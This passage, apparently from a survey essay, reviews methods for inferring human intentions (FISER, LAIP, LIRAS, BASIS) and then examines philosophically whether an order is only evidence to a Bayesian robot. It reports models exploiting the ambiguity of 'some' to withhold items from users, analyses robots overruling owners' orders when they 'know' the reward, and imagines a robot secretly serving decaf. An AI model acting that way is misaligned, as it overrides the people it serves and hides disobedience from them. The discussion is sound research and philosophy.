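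Another design has a language model write out what the person seems to want before it chooses an action. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) introduced one such method, FISER. Its "social reasoning" stage infers the goal from what the person has said and done, and its "embodied reasoning" stage turns the goal into actions the robot can carry out. People can read the inferred goal, such as "The person is cleaning the picture frames," but it leaves out the possibility that the person is cleaning the whole shelf.

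In the third design, a Bayesian program keeps a probability for every goal and uses a language model to supply numbers that a designer would otherwise have to work out. CLIPS, for example, uses a language model to score sentences. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. In its system, LAIP, the language model proposes the hypotheses, assigns each one a prior and estimates how likely each action would be if that hypothesis were true. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

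| Design | Where the uncertainty is | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction straight to behaviour | In the probabilities of the next movement or word | The behaviour and, with special tools, the network's internal activity |
| Written intent, then action | Mostly lost once the model has written down one intent | The written intent, which may not be what determines the action |
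| Bayesian program containing a language model | In a list of goals with probabilities | Every goal, prior and likelihood, but not why the language model chose those numbers |

The difference matters when more evidence arrives. Suppose the program assigns a 60% probability to cleaning the frames and 40% to cleaning the whole shelf. The person then says something three times as probable if they are cleaning the whole shelf than if they are cleaning the frames, so the program updates the probabilities to 33% and 67%. A system that passed on only the sentence about picture frames has no probabilities to update, so it has to reinterpret the whole scene. Language models can do that because they normally reread the entire conversation before each reply, but they may not weigh the evidence correctly.

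### What explicit updating adds

Explicit inference offers several guarantees that a language model does not. Once the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods are fixed, Bayes' rule determines the conclusion, and the order of the evidence doesn't affect it. A robot can start learning from gestures as soon as it has a likelihood for them. If it reaches a strange conclusion, its owner can find the prior or likelihood responsible and change it.

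Gelpí and colleagues tested whether this makes a practical difference. In their first study, someone looking for lunch starts within sight of an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until the Japanese restaurant comes into view, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. Someone who preferred Chinese food would have had no reason to walk on. GPT-4o listed 20 hypotheses, including this one, and LAIP gave it a probability of 48.4%. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, it gave the same hypothesis 1.2%, less than the 5% it would get if all 20 were equally probable. Two other prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, raised the probability that the person preferred Chinese food, which is what the person ended up eating.

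In a second study with seven language models, Gelpí and colleagues compared LAIP, which does the final calculation in code, with a version in which the language model still estimated the likelihoods separately but did that calculation itself. GPT-4o, the strongest model, did about equally well either way, so its benefit came mainly from considering what the person would do under each hypothesis in turn. Two weaker models, Gemma 2 and Mixtral, did significantly better with the code. Considering each hypothesis separately requires many calls to the language model, with 20 hypotheses taking 20 calls at every step.

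Considering each hypothesis also shows when behaviour isn't evidence. If someone with a cold would order soup whatever their tastes, the order is equally likely under every hypothesis about those tastes, so it doesn't favour any of them. In another of the paper's examples, a woman named Alice chooses something to eat on four occasions, and on three of them illness or a limited choice keeps her from the food she likes. LAIP gave a total probability of 37% to the two hypotheses that matched her real tastes, for Thai and Indian food. GPT-4o alone gave them 5%, and put 62% on hypotheses about plain or comfort food. This was a single story, though, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

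*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models use evidence as it accumulates. Each problem listed an average of 14 possible goals, such as different ways to stack blocks or deliver parcels. The models received between 10% and 100% of someone's actions and had to score each goal, without any examples or training for the task. The paper compared them with a conventional program that works out which actions every route to a goal must include and scores the goal by the share of those actions observed so far.

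| Share of actions seen | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 47% | 67% | 45% |
| 50% | 36% | 45% | 77% | 69% |
| 100% | 45% | 79% | 97% | 99% |

The table shows how often the true goal was among those tied for the highest score. This measure overstates how well GPT-OSS-20B did at the start, when it named almost five goals per problem and the conventional program named 1.3. By the end, GPT-OSS-20B was nearly as accurate as the program and named about as few goals. GPT-4o was no more accurate when it saw ten times as many actions.

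Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, did much better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model when Gusmão and colleagues ran the tests. The likely reason is that the prompt required the scores before any explanation. GPT-OSS-20B produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, so it evidently reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200, which leaves little room for reasoning beyond the answer itself. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 can recognise goals when it reasons at length first. GPT-OSS-20B's scores do show that a language model can accumulate evidence without a Bayesian program around it.

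GPT-4o's explanations were less reassuring as a guide to its beliefs. It justified one choice by stating that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, when several did. In other cases, it identified the facts that separated the goals, even though it had given every goal the same score. GPT-4o wrote the explanations after the scores, so they could not have guided the scoring, and the test doesn't show whether reasoning written beforehand would be more faithful.

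### Avoiding the hand-built model

Every speaker model is a theory of how people talk, and each is wrong somewhere. The speaker in CLIPS can't forbid anything, and the reward-rational choice model needs a list of everything the person could have said. Bayes' rule doesn't correct these mistakes and can turn them into confident conclusions. End-to-end training avoids them because the model learns directly from what people say and which responses work, without a theory of how people talk. It can therefore pick up patterns that nobody has described, in vocabulary that nobody has listed, and it can improve with more data and computing power without anyone redesigning a speaker model. It also doesn't have to reduce information about a person to a reward function or a sentence, which would lose whatever didn't fit.

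One reply is to have a language model write the Bayesian model too. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying and colleagues do this with a system called LIRAS. A language model reads a description of a situation and writes a program that specifies the objects, the possible actions and their effects. It also writes down what the person might want, what they can see and which actions might take effort. Next, it translates a video of the scene into the program's terms, one grid square at a time. An inference engine then uses explicit inverse planning to work out which goals and beliefs would make the person's behaviour sensible.

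The language in these tests describes the world rather than giving orders, but it can change what an action suggests about the player's goal. In one maze, a player heads for a blue key at the top right. If each key works only once, people think the player is most likely to want gem B. If people are told that a key opens every door of its colour, they think gems A and B are about equally likely, because the blue key now leads to both. LIRAS made the same adjustment. OpenAI's o3 did the reverse, rating the two gems about equally likely when each key worked only once and favouring gem B alone when keys were reusable.

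The table shows how closely each system's judgments correlated with people's. LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model. The middle column shows the same model given the same program but no inference engine, so the model had to estimate the answers itself.

| Task | LIRAS | Without the inference engine | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a student believes about food trucks | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Which food the student wants | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
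| How much an astronaut values each package | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| How costly the astronaut finds each terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Maze with reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Maze where keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |

Having the right program therefore helped Gemini 2.0 Flash little without the engine. The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret because o3 worked from the images and never received the program. It may have misread some scenes that it could have reasoned about correctly. Giving it the program would have separated errors in reading the scenes from errors in reasoning.

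LIRAS also leaves out some uncertainty. It generates programs until one runs, then uses only that one for the scene. It gives a probability for each goal but doesn't account for the possibility that the program has the rules wrong, much as Pan and colleagues' translator uses only one formula per sentence. Ying and colleagues had to list the available actions in the text, and the method works only on grids. LIRAS replaces the hand-built model with instructions for building one, which reduces the work but doesn't eliminate it.

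### Does writing out the intent help?

HandMeThat is a set of household scenes in which someone takes several steps towards a goal and then makes a vague request, such as "Hand me the dusty one." FISER performed 70% better on it than the best competing way of prompting a language model. The method exists in two versions, a small network trained from scratch and a prompt for GPT-4 Turbo.

*CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tests the FISER prompt on newer models and compares it with a new method, CEMIR, which has no separate stage for inferring the goal. For each of the person's actions, CEMIR generates a short description and a realistic picture and adds both to the prompt. On 400 scenes, GPT-5 succeeded 28.7% of the time with FISER and 29.1% with CEMIR. None of the 16 comparisons, across four models and four levels of difficulty, showed a significant difference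 between the methods. The difference between FISER's scores with the weakest and strongest models was far larger than the difference between the two methods.

| Level | What the request requires | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taking the words literally | 22% | 81% |
| 2 | Inferring the goal from earlier actions | 6% | 18% |
| 3 | Also considering the choice of words | 4% | 8% |
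| 4 | Also knowing the person's preferences | 4% | 7% |

These results support the argument from scale mainly for literal requests, where the stronger model gained 60 percentage points. It gained 12 when it had to infer the goal and about 4 on the harder levels. Some failures at level 4 are unavoidable because the scene doesn't contain enough information to determine what the person wants. The models also had only one attempt per scene, so they couldn't ask clarifying questions.

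The study doesn't show whether FISER's written intent still helps, because it didn't include a plain prompt for comparison. CEMIR's pictures and descriptions may add nothing, since they contain only information already in the text. FISER's separate stages may also add nothing with a model like GPT-5, which normally reasons before it answers and may infer the person's goal without being told to. Alternatively, both methods may improve on a plain prompt by the same amount.

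The maze tests in Saad and colleagues' *Theory of Mind in Action* suggest that having a model write out the intent isn't enough. Their Instruction Inference task has 20 instructions, of which eight are clear, six leave something out and six have more than one reading. Both prompts they tried required the model to state the human's intention before planning. With the simpler prompt, which gave the models essentially the same information as the human participants, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 still fell well short of people. They reached the human level only with the other prompt, which added worked examples and told them to infer the desired gem from the human's movements, the instruction and the layout. Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, found the right goal 5% of the time with the simpler prompt and 30% with the other.

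Stating the right intention also didn't guarantee the right plan. With the better prompt, GPT-4o named the correct gem in 85% of scenarios but gave a fully correct sequence of actions in 75%. People had a similar gap, between 80% and 71%.

### Requests based on a false belief

In most of the models described so far, the speaker may choose words badly but understands the situation. Real users are often mistaken about it, as when a programmer sees an error about a missing package and tells a coding agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but in a different Python environment from the one the program is running in. Reinstalling it there follows the instruction but doesn't fix the error.

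In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experienced software engineers examine 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 47 of them, the opening instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. The agents recognised the problem and acted on it in nine of these cases (19.1%) and followed the instruction literally in 22. In the other 16, they asked about details without questioning the user's mistaken picture of the problem, and such questions don't help much.

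The 47% probably overstates how often instructions are flawed, because Ruan and colleagues included only conversations with more than eight turns, and a conversation is more likely to be long if the first instruction was bad.

Ruan and colleagues also built a benchmark, BASIS, with 390 invented cases in which a user's request rests on a false belief. The cases cover software, education, culture and personal preferences. In one, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were stock concentrate. They first prompted each model simply to help, then prompted it to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in its solution. They also tried the second prompt with ten earlier turns of the user's interaction. Another language model scored the solutions from 0 to 100 against a checklist. The table shows the scores averaged over the four subjects.

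| Model | Asked for a solution | Told to infer the user's beliefs | The same, with ten earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |

A general instruction to think step by step raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score only from 24 to 26, so what the model reasoned about mattered more than whether it reasoned. The models could evidently infer more about the user than they used when simply asked to help. But ten turns of extra evidence improved the solutions more than the prompt did.

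The prompt may help less in practice, because every case in BASIS contains a false belief and a model told to look for one will always be right to find it. The test can't measure how often the same prompt would lead a model to correct a user who was right, and users were right in 53 of the 100 real conversations.

An explicit model could handle the missing package by including the user's beliefs among its hypotheses. Ruan and colleagues write down Bayes' rule for this case, with the belief as the unknown, but only to describe the problem. LIRAS and LAIP do calculate with false beliefs, such as a mistaken belief about whether a restaurant is open. For the package, a person or a program would have to propose the hypothesis that the user is in the wrong Python environment, and language models are good at proposing such hypotheses.

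GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were already out when *BASIS* appeared, but none of these studies tested them or any newer model. The low scores apply only to the models and prompts tested, so current models may do better.

### Training a language model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

Another way to combine the two approaches is to use explicit inference only during training. Qiu and colleagues did this with the Bayesian agent that learned simulated customers' tastes from their flight choices. They trained language models to imitate the agent's recommendation in each of five rounds. For comparison, they trained separate copies of the same models on the flight the customer really wanted.

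The Bayesian teacher is often wrong in the early rounds, but its recommendations give the model a consistent rule to learn because they depend only on what the model has also seen. The right answers in those rounds often depend on tastes that the customer hasn't yet revealed, so a model trained on them has to learn from labels that its evidence doesn't support. With enough examples, this noise would largely average out, but training on the teacher's recommendations avoids it from the start.

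In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (October 2026) tested how deep the imitation goes by comparing the models' choices, the probabilities behind those choices and the beliefs about the customer behind the probabilities. To read the beliefs, they trained probes, simple formulas that estimate the customer's tastes from the network's internal activity. These results are for Gemma-2 9B.

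| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian teacher | Trained on the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian agent's choice (chance is 0.33) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Correlation with the agent's uncertainty about the choice | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Distance between decoded and correct beliefs before the last choice (0 is perfect) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Agreement after the researchers inserted a new belief (chance is about 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.52 |

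The first row is expected, since the Bayes-trained model learned to match those choices. The last row is more informative because it tests whether a model's recommendations depend on its beliefs about the customer. To insert a belief, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the network's activity over customers with a strong preference, such as for low prices, and blended the average into its activity for another customer. If a recommendation depends on the belief, it should change when, and only when, the Bayesian agent's would. The Bayes-trained model usually passed this test, while the other model did little better than chance.

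Tsvilodub and colleagues also used the beliefs decoded from each network to calculate the best flight exactly. For the Bayes-trained model, agreement with the Bayesian agent rose only from 0.84 to 0.86, so the model was already using nearly everything the probes could find. For the other model, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so it had better information about the customer than its recommendations reflected. BASIS found much the same gap when models were simply asked to help.

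A trained network like this takes less computation to run than a Bayesian program and doesn't need a list of hypotheses after training, but it is harder to inspect. Tsvilodub and colleagues could train their probes only because an exact calculation gave them the correct belief for every example, and nothing comparable exists for what a real person wants. A belief that probes can decode may also have no effect on behaviour. In the network's upper layers, the probes could still decode the customer's tastes, but inserting different tastes there no longer changed the recommendation.

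The task was also much easier than interpreting instructions, because the simulated customers had four fixed tastes, made no mistakes and did not speak. Training on a Bayesian teacher for free-form speech would still require writing a speaker model.

### Understanding the user and serving someone else

A model can infer what a user means and still not act on it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave language models a goal that conflicted with the user's.

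The setup prompt told the model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible but also to comply with users' requests. A user then asked for "some" gold rings.

When Choi and colleagues asked the models what a user requesting "some" objects meant, all but the smallest model always answered that the user wanted more than one. Llama-3.1-70B still handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one, even when it had 10,000. Neither model gave more of cheap objects, such as paper clips, than of expensive ones, although a person would have less reason to hold back cheap objects. In its written reasoning, Llama noted that "some" was ambiguous and chose the interpretation that let it keep the most objects.

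Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 behaved differently, giving more than one object. But in a card game whose scoring rule had the form "A and B or C", the points depended on how the player grouped the conditions, and Claude was the most likely to choose the convenient, higher-scoring reading, though it did so far from every time.

The conflicting goal came from the setup prompt, so the results don't show that the models had selfish aims. The models had instructions from two parties and satisfied one to the other's detriment. Commercial assistants are often in that position. A shop might tell its assistant to keep refunds low, and a customer might then ask for "some compensation".

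A literal listener would also hand over one ring, but because it never considers what the user wants. Llama could identify what the user wanted and gave one ring anyway, so better inference alone would not have helped the user. A Bayesian program could also infer what the user wants and then ignore it, if its planner maximised the shop's reward instead of the user's. But in a program, the estimate of what the user wants and the reward that the planner maximises are separate pieces of code, and an auditor can check whether one feeds into the other. With a language model, the auditor has to rely on tests like this one, which may not cover the cases that matter.

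## What a command does besides give evidence

A model that serves two parties can interpret a user's command correctly and still act against it. Even a robot that serves only the user can ignore a command if it already knows what the user wants.

### When the robot already knows the reward

Suppose a kitchen robot is certain that its owner prefers coffee to tea. Write r* for the owner's true reward function. Then for any order u and any action a,

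if P(r*) = 1, then P(r* | u) = 1, so the expected reward of a after hearing u is r*(a)

Nothing in r*(a) depends on u, so the best action is the same whatever the owner says. The robot brings coffee whether the owner asks for tea or coffee, so even when it does what the owner asked, the order is not the reason. The robot in Milli and colleagues' simulations approaches this state as it learns, so its obedience falls.

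The objection applies to any view on which language matters only for the information it carries. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment requires language because alignment is mainly a problem of one party knowing things the other doesn't. In the economic theory behind this argument, someone who knew everything a hired agent knows could write a contract that controlled the agent completely. In the Bayesian models, however, the robot becomes fully informed and the person loses control.

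Philosophers have a similar dispute about requests. Enoch (2011), in *Giving Practical Reasons*, imagines asking you to read a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest you. The request gives you a reason to read it that you didn't have before. Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, defends the "epistemic account", on which a request gives you a reason only by revealing information, such as what the speaker wants. You would have had the same reason if you had learned this some other way. "Almost nobody likes the epistemic account," Weltman admits, but the Bayesian models treat orders this way.

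Weltman (2024), in *The Paper Chase Case and Epistemic Accounts of Request Normativity*, considers a listener who already knows what the speaker wants. You know that a colleague wants your comments on a draft, and you slip out the back door whenever the colleague approaches. If a request only gives information, you seem to have no reason to avoid it. Weltman answers that you leave so that you can later pretend you didn't know. If someone in your office has just said aloud that the colleague is coming to ask, leaving is pointless, even though the colleague still hasn't asked. In another case, you know that a friend will soon need someone to feed their cats, so you arrange to be away. This seems about as bad as refusing, which suggests that you had a reason to help before anyone asked.

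These cases make the epistemic account more plausible for requests between friends. But in each case, the speaker asks for exactly what the listener knows they want. The kitchen robot's case is harder because its owner asks for tea when the robot "knows" that coffee is better.

### Command and counsel

Hobbes warned in *Leviathan* (1651) that people confuse commands with counsel because both use the words "Do this". He defined a command as one given "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it", and said it aims at the speaker's benefit. Counsel comes with reasons based on the listener's benefit. People can oblige themselves to obey commands, for example by a covenant, but nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, because the person who ignores it bears the harm.

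An order to a Bayesian robot fits neither Hobbes's definition of command nor his definition of counsel. Like a command, it is meant to benefit the speaker, but the robot follows it only because of that benefit, which is how a listener treats counsel. Hobbes's argument that counsel can't oblige also fails here, because the speaker, not the robot, is harmed if the order is ignored.

H. L. A. Hart gave a more exact account of what a command adds. As Hurd explains in *Challenging Authority* (1991), Hart introduced the content-independent reason, which comes from the fact that someone said to do a thing and not from the merits of doing it. Within limits, the same speaker could have commanded the opposite and given an equally good reason to do that. Hart also thought that a commander means to cut off the listener's own deliberation. Joseph Raz built both ideas into his account of authority. For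 Raz, an authoritative order is a reason to do what it says and also a reason not to act on the considerations against doing it. The order is pre-emptive, meaning that it replaces the listener's own judgement instead of adding to it.

Hurd uses these ideas to distinguish advice, requests and commands. Advice is only evidence about reasons that already exist. A request adds a reason, and a command also excludes the reasons against complying. Suppose the robot knows that coffee is worth 1 to its owner and tea is worth 0, and the owner says, "Tea, please."

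| How the robot treats the order | Coffee | Tea | Robot serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Request that adds 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Coffee |
| Request that adds 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Tea |
| Command | Its advantage doesn't count | Ordered | Tea |

Hurd's example of a command is a red traffic light at two in the morning, on an empty road with perfect visibility. The driver can see it is safe to go, so the light is useless as evidence, but most of us would still feel we should wait.

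Hurd doesn't think it is rational to feel bound by an order. If an order can require us to act against the balance of reasons as we see it, obeying it seems irrational by definition. Hurd concludes that if laws have any authority, it is the authority of good advice. The Bayesian modeller's position is similar, since the modeller can accept that people feel bound by orders but deny that a well-designed robot should.

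### Obeying because it gives better results

Raz's defence of authority is close to the evidential view. According to Owens in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Raz holds that the reason to let someone else decide for you is that you are then more likely to do what you ought to do anyway. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.

The drinks machine from the supervision model shows how close the two views are. Suppose the machine assigns a 90% probability to a user preferring tea, and the user orders coffee. By the normal justification thesis, the machine should obey if the user orders the right drink more than 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same threshold. The order multiplies the odds for coffee by the odds that the user orders correctly, so coffee becomes the more probable preference only if those odds are better than 9 to 1. The machine therefore refused the first order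 for coffee at β = 1 and obeyed it at β = 3.

Raz's account therefore doesn't help the owner whose robot already knows the reward. No fallible person can improve on a robot that is certain and right, so on his account the owner has no authority over it.

The two views give different answers when the robot's own judgement is faulty. For example, the drinks machine would do better to obey if its prior greatly underestimated how many users prefer coffee. Pre-emption would help here, because the machine goes wrong by weighing the order against a bad prior. But the machine can't tell that its prior is bad. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* discusses Raz's further condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, which this machine can't do.

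If the machine had grounds to doubt its prior, Hurd would say that it had acquired more evidence. Raz illustrates exclusion with someone who is too tired to judge a business deal and turns it down without relying on their own assessment of it. Hurd replies that tiredness is only evidence that the assessment may be wrong. A Bayesian would likewise build the doubt into the prior. I think this reply works in principle, but it assumes that the designer can say how the prior might be wrong, and nobody anticipates the most damaging errors.

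*Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall, 2011) objects that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind. You might invest more wisely by doing whatever your banker says, but that doesn't entitle the banker to your obedience. The same goes for the robot's owner. People usually expect a robot to obey them because the robot and the coffee are theirs, not because they have chosen drinks well in the past.

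### What an imperative means

According to Kaufmann, a speaker who says "Close the door!" as a command conveys that they want the door closed, that the listener can close it, that the listener might not do so otherwise, and that the listener will now try. Linguistic theories of imperatives differ over which of these belong to the meaning of the sentence and which the listener infers from the situation.

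Condoravdi and Lauer, in *Imperatives* (2012), include the speaker's preference in the meaning of an imperative, but not obligation. They point out that people also use imperatives for wishes ("Get well soon!"), offers ("Have a cookie") and directions to strangers, none of which oblige anyone. An imperative creates an obligation only if the speaker has authority over the listener.

They call this preference an effective preference. People want many incompatible things, but to act they have to settle on a consistent ranking, and an imperative commits the speaker to act as though its content is at the top of that ranking. Because the speaker makes this commitment just by uttering the imperative, "You're lying, you don't want me to" is an odd reply to "Give me an aspirin!", though it is a sensible reply to "I want you to give me an aspirin."

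Paul Portner's theory focuses on the listener instead. Each person in a conversation has a to-do list, and an imperative adds an item to the listener's. Everyone then judges the listener's actions as rational and cooperative to the extent that those actions help complete the list. Condoravdi and Lauer object that "Have a drink!" would then commit a guest to drinking, and that "Please, don't rain!" has no listener whose list it could add to. One possible defence is that an imperative only proposes an item, which the listener can turn down. Condoravdi and Lauer reply that even someone who accepts advice hasn't committed to following it.

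The to-do list describes blindly obedient robots well, and also the early systems that turned each command into a task and discarded it when the task was done. The Bayesian models fit Condoravdi and Lauer's theory better, since both treat an order as an expression of what the speaker prefers. The fit isn't perfect, though. Someone who loves coffee may ask for tea because of a headache. Their effective preference is for tea, and the order expresses it correctly, but a robot whose reward function represents only their usual tastes will treat the order as a mistake.

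### If the owner has changed their mind

The modeller can reply that real rewards aren't fixed. Suppose the robot was certain yesterday that its owner preferred coffee, but there is a 10% chance that the preference changed overnight. The odds today are then 9 to 1 in favour of coffee, and the owner orders tea. These are the drinks machine's starting odds with the drinks swapped, so the robot obeys an owner with β = 3 and overrules one with β = 1. Because the owner's preference can keep changing, the robot never stays certain for long, so it can always learn something from the next order.

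This also explains corrections better. When someone says "Bring coffee. No, bring tea," Condoravdi and Lauer's theory implies that the speaker's effective preference has changed, because coffee and tea can't both be at the top of one consistent ranking. A robot that assumes a fixed reward counts one order for each drink, so the orders cancel out and it returns to what it believed before either one.

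This only partly answers the objection. It shows that a robot will rarely know the current reward, but the order is still just evidence, and it would be redundant again if the robot could detect the headache from the owner's face. The reply is stronger if people sometimes make up their minds by ordering. Someone who has no preference until they say "tea" hasn't given the robot anything to detect beforehand. But then the order helps create the preference as well as reporting it, so defending the reply this way means conceding that orders do more than give evidence.

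### If the owner knows something the robot doesn't

A robot can know exactly what its owner values and still not know which action is best. Suppose the delivery robot knows its owner wants the parcel to arrive quickly and dry, and it plans to cross the shallow water on a raised chassis. The owner, who has just seen the river rising, says, "Take the road." The robot learns nothing about the reward from this command, but it should still obey. Milli and colleagues' model leaves this case out because it assumes that the person and the robot see the same features of every action.

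This reply defeats the objection as stated, since knowing the reward is no longer enough to make the order redundant. But it treats the order as advice. Condoravdi and Lauer describe a stranger in Palo Alto who tells someone how to get to San Francisco: "Take the train that leaves from over there in 10 minutes." The stranger doesn't need to care whether the other person goes, and the sentence is useful only because the stranger knows about the train. The owner's order about the road works the same way. Once the robot can see the river, it is like the driver at the red light, and this reply gives it no reason to wait.

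### If being obeyed matters to the owner

The modeller can also put obedience into the reward. Let v(a) be the value of an action apart from any order, and let k be how much it matters to the owner that the robot does what they said:

r(a, u) = v(a) + k if a is the action ordered, and v(a) otherwise

Now the best action depends on the order even when the robot knows v and k exactly. If coffee is worth 1 more than tea and k is 1.5, the robot brings tea if the owner asks for it and coffee otherwise.

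Enoch describes requests in a similar way. The listener already has a conditional reason to do a certain thing if asked, and asking makes the condition true. A Jotwell review of Enoch's work gives a simpler example of triggering a reason, in which a higher price gives you a reason to buy less of something without changing your views on how much you should spend. Weltman would say that the epistemic account can accept all this. Ignoring a request can be rude, and we have reason not to be rude, but anything else that made it equally rude not to do the same thing would give us the same reason.

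This is the only one of the three replies that fully answers the objection, but it gives up the claim that an order is only evidence. The robot still maximises expected reward, so the modeller can keep most of the model. However, the robot receives a request in Hurd's sense rather than a command, because a large enough difference in v will still outweigh k. Making k larger than any possible difference would turn every order into a command, including the toddler's order to stop the car. Carey's proposal that robots should obey some orders whatever they believe is closer to what Hart and Raz had in mind, but it takes those orders out of the reward calculation.

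It also matters why the owner wants obedience. If k stands for the annoyance of being overruled, disobedience that the owner never notices carries no penalty, and a robot that thinks its owner should cut down on caffeine has a reason to serve decaf in secret. To rule this out, k has to represent the owner's interest in deciding for themselves, which secret disobedience harms even if they never find out.

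Finally, the robot can't learn k from orders. An owner who expects the robot to obey will get k whichever drink they order, so k raises the value of every option equally and cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. An owner who cares deeply about being obeyed therefore gives the same orders as one who doesn't care. Only their reactions to disobedience would differ, and in the supervision model the person never reacts.
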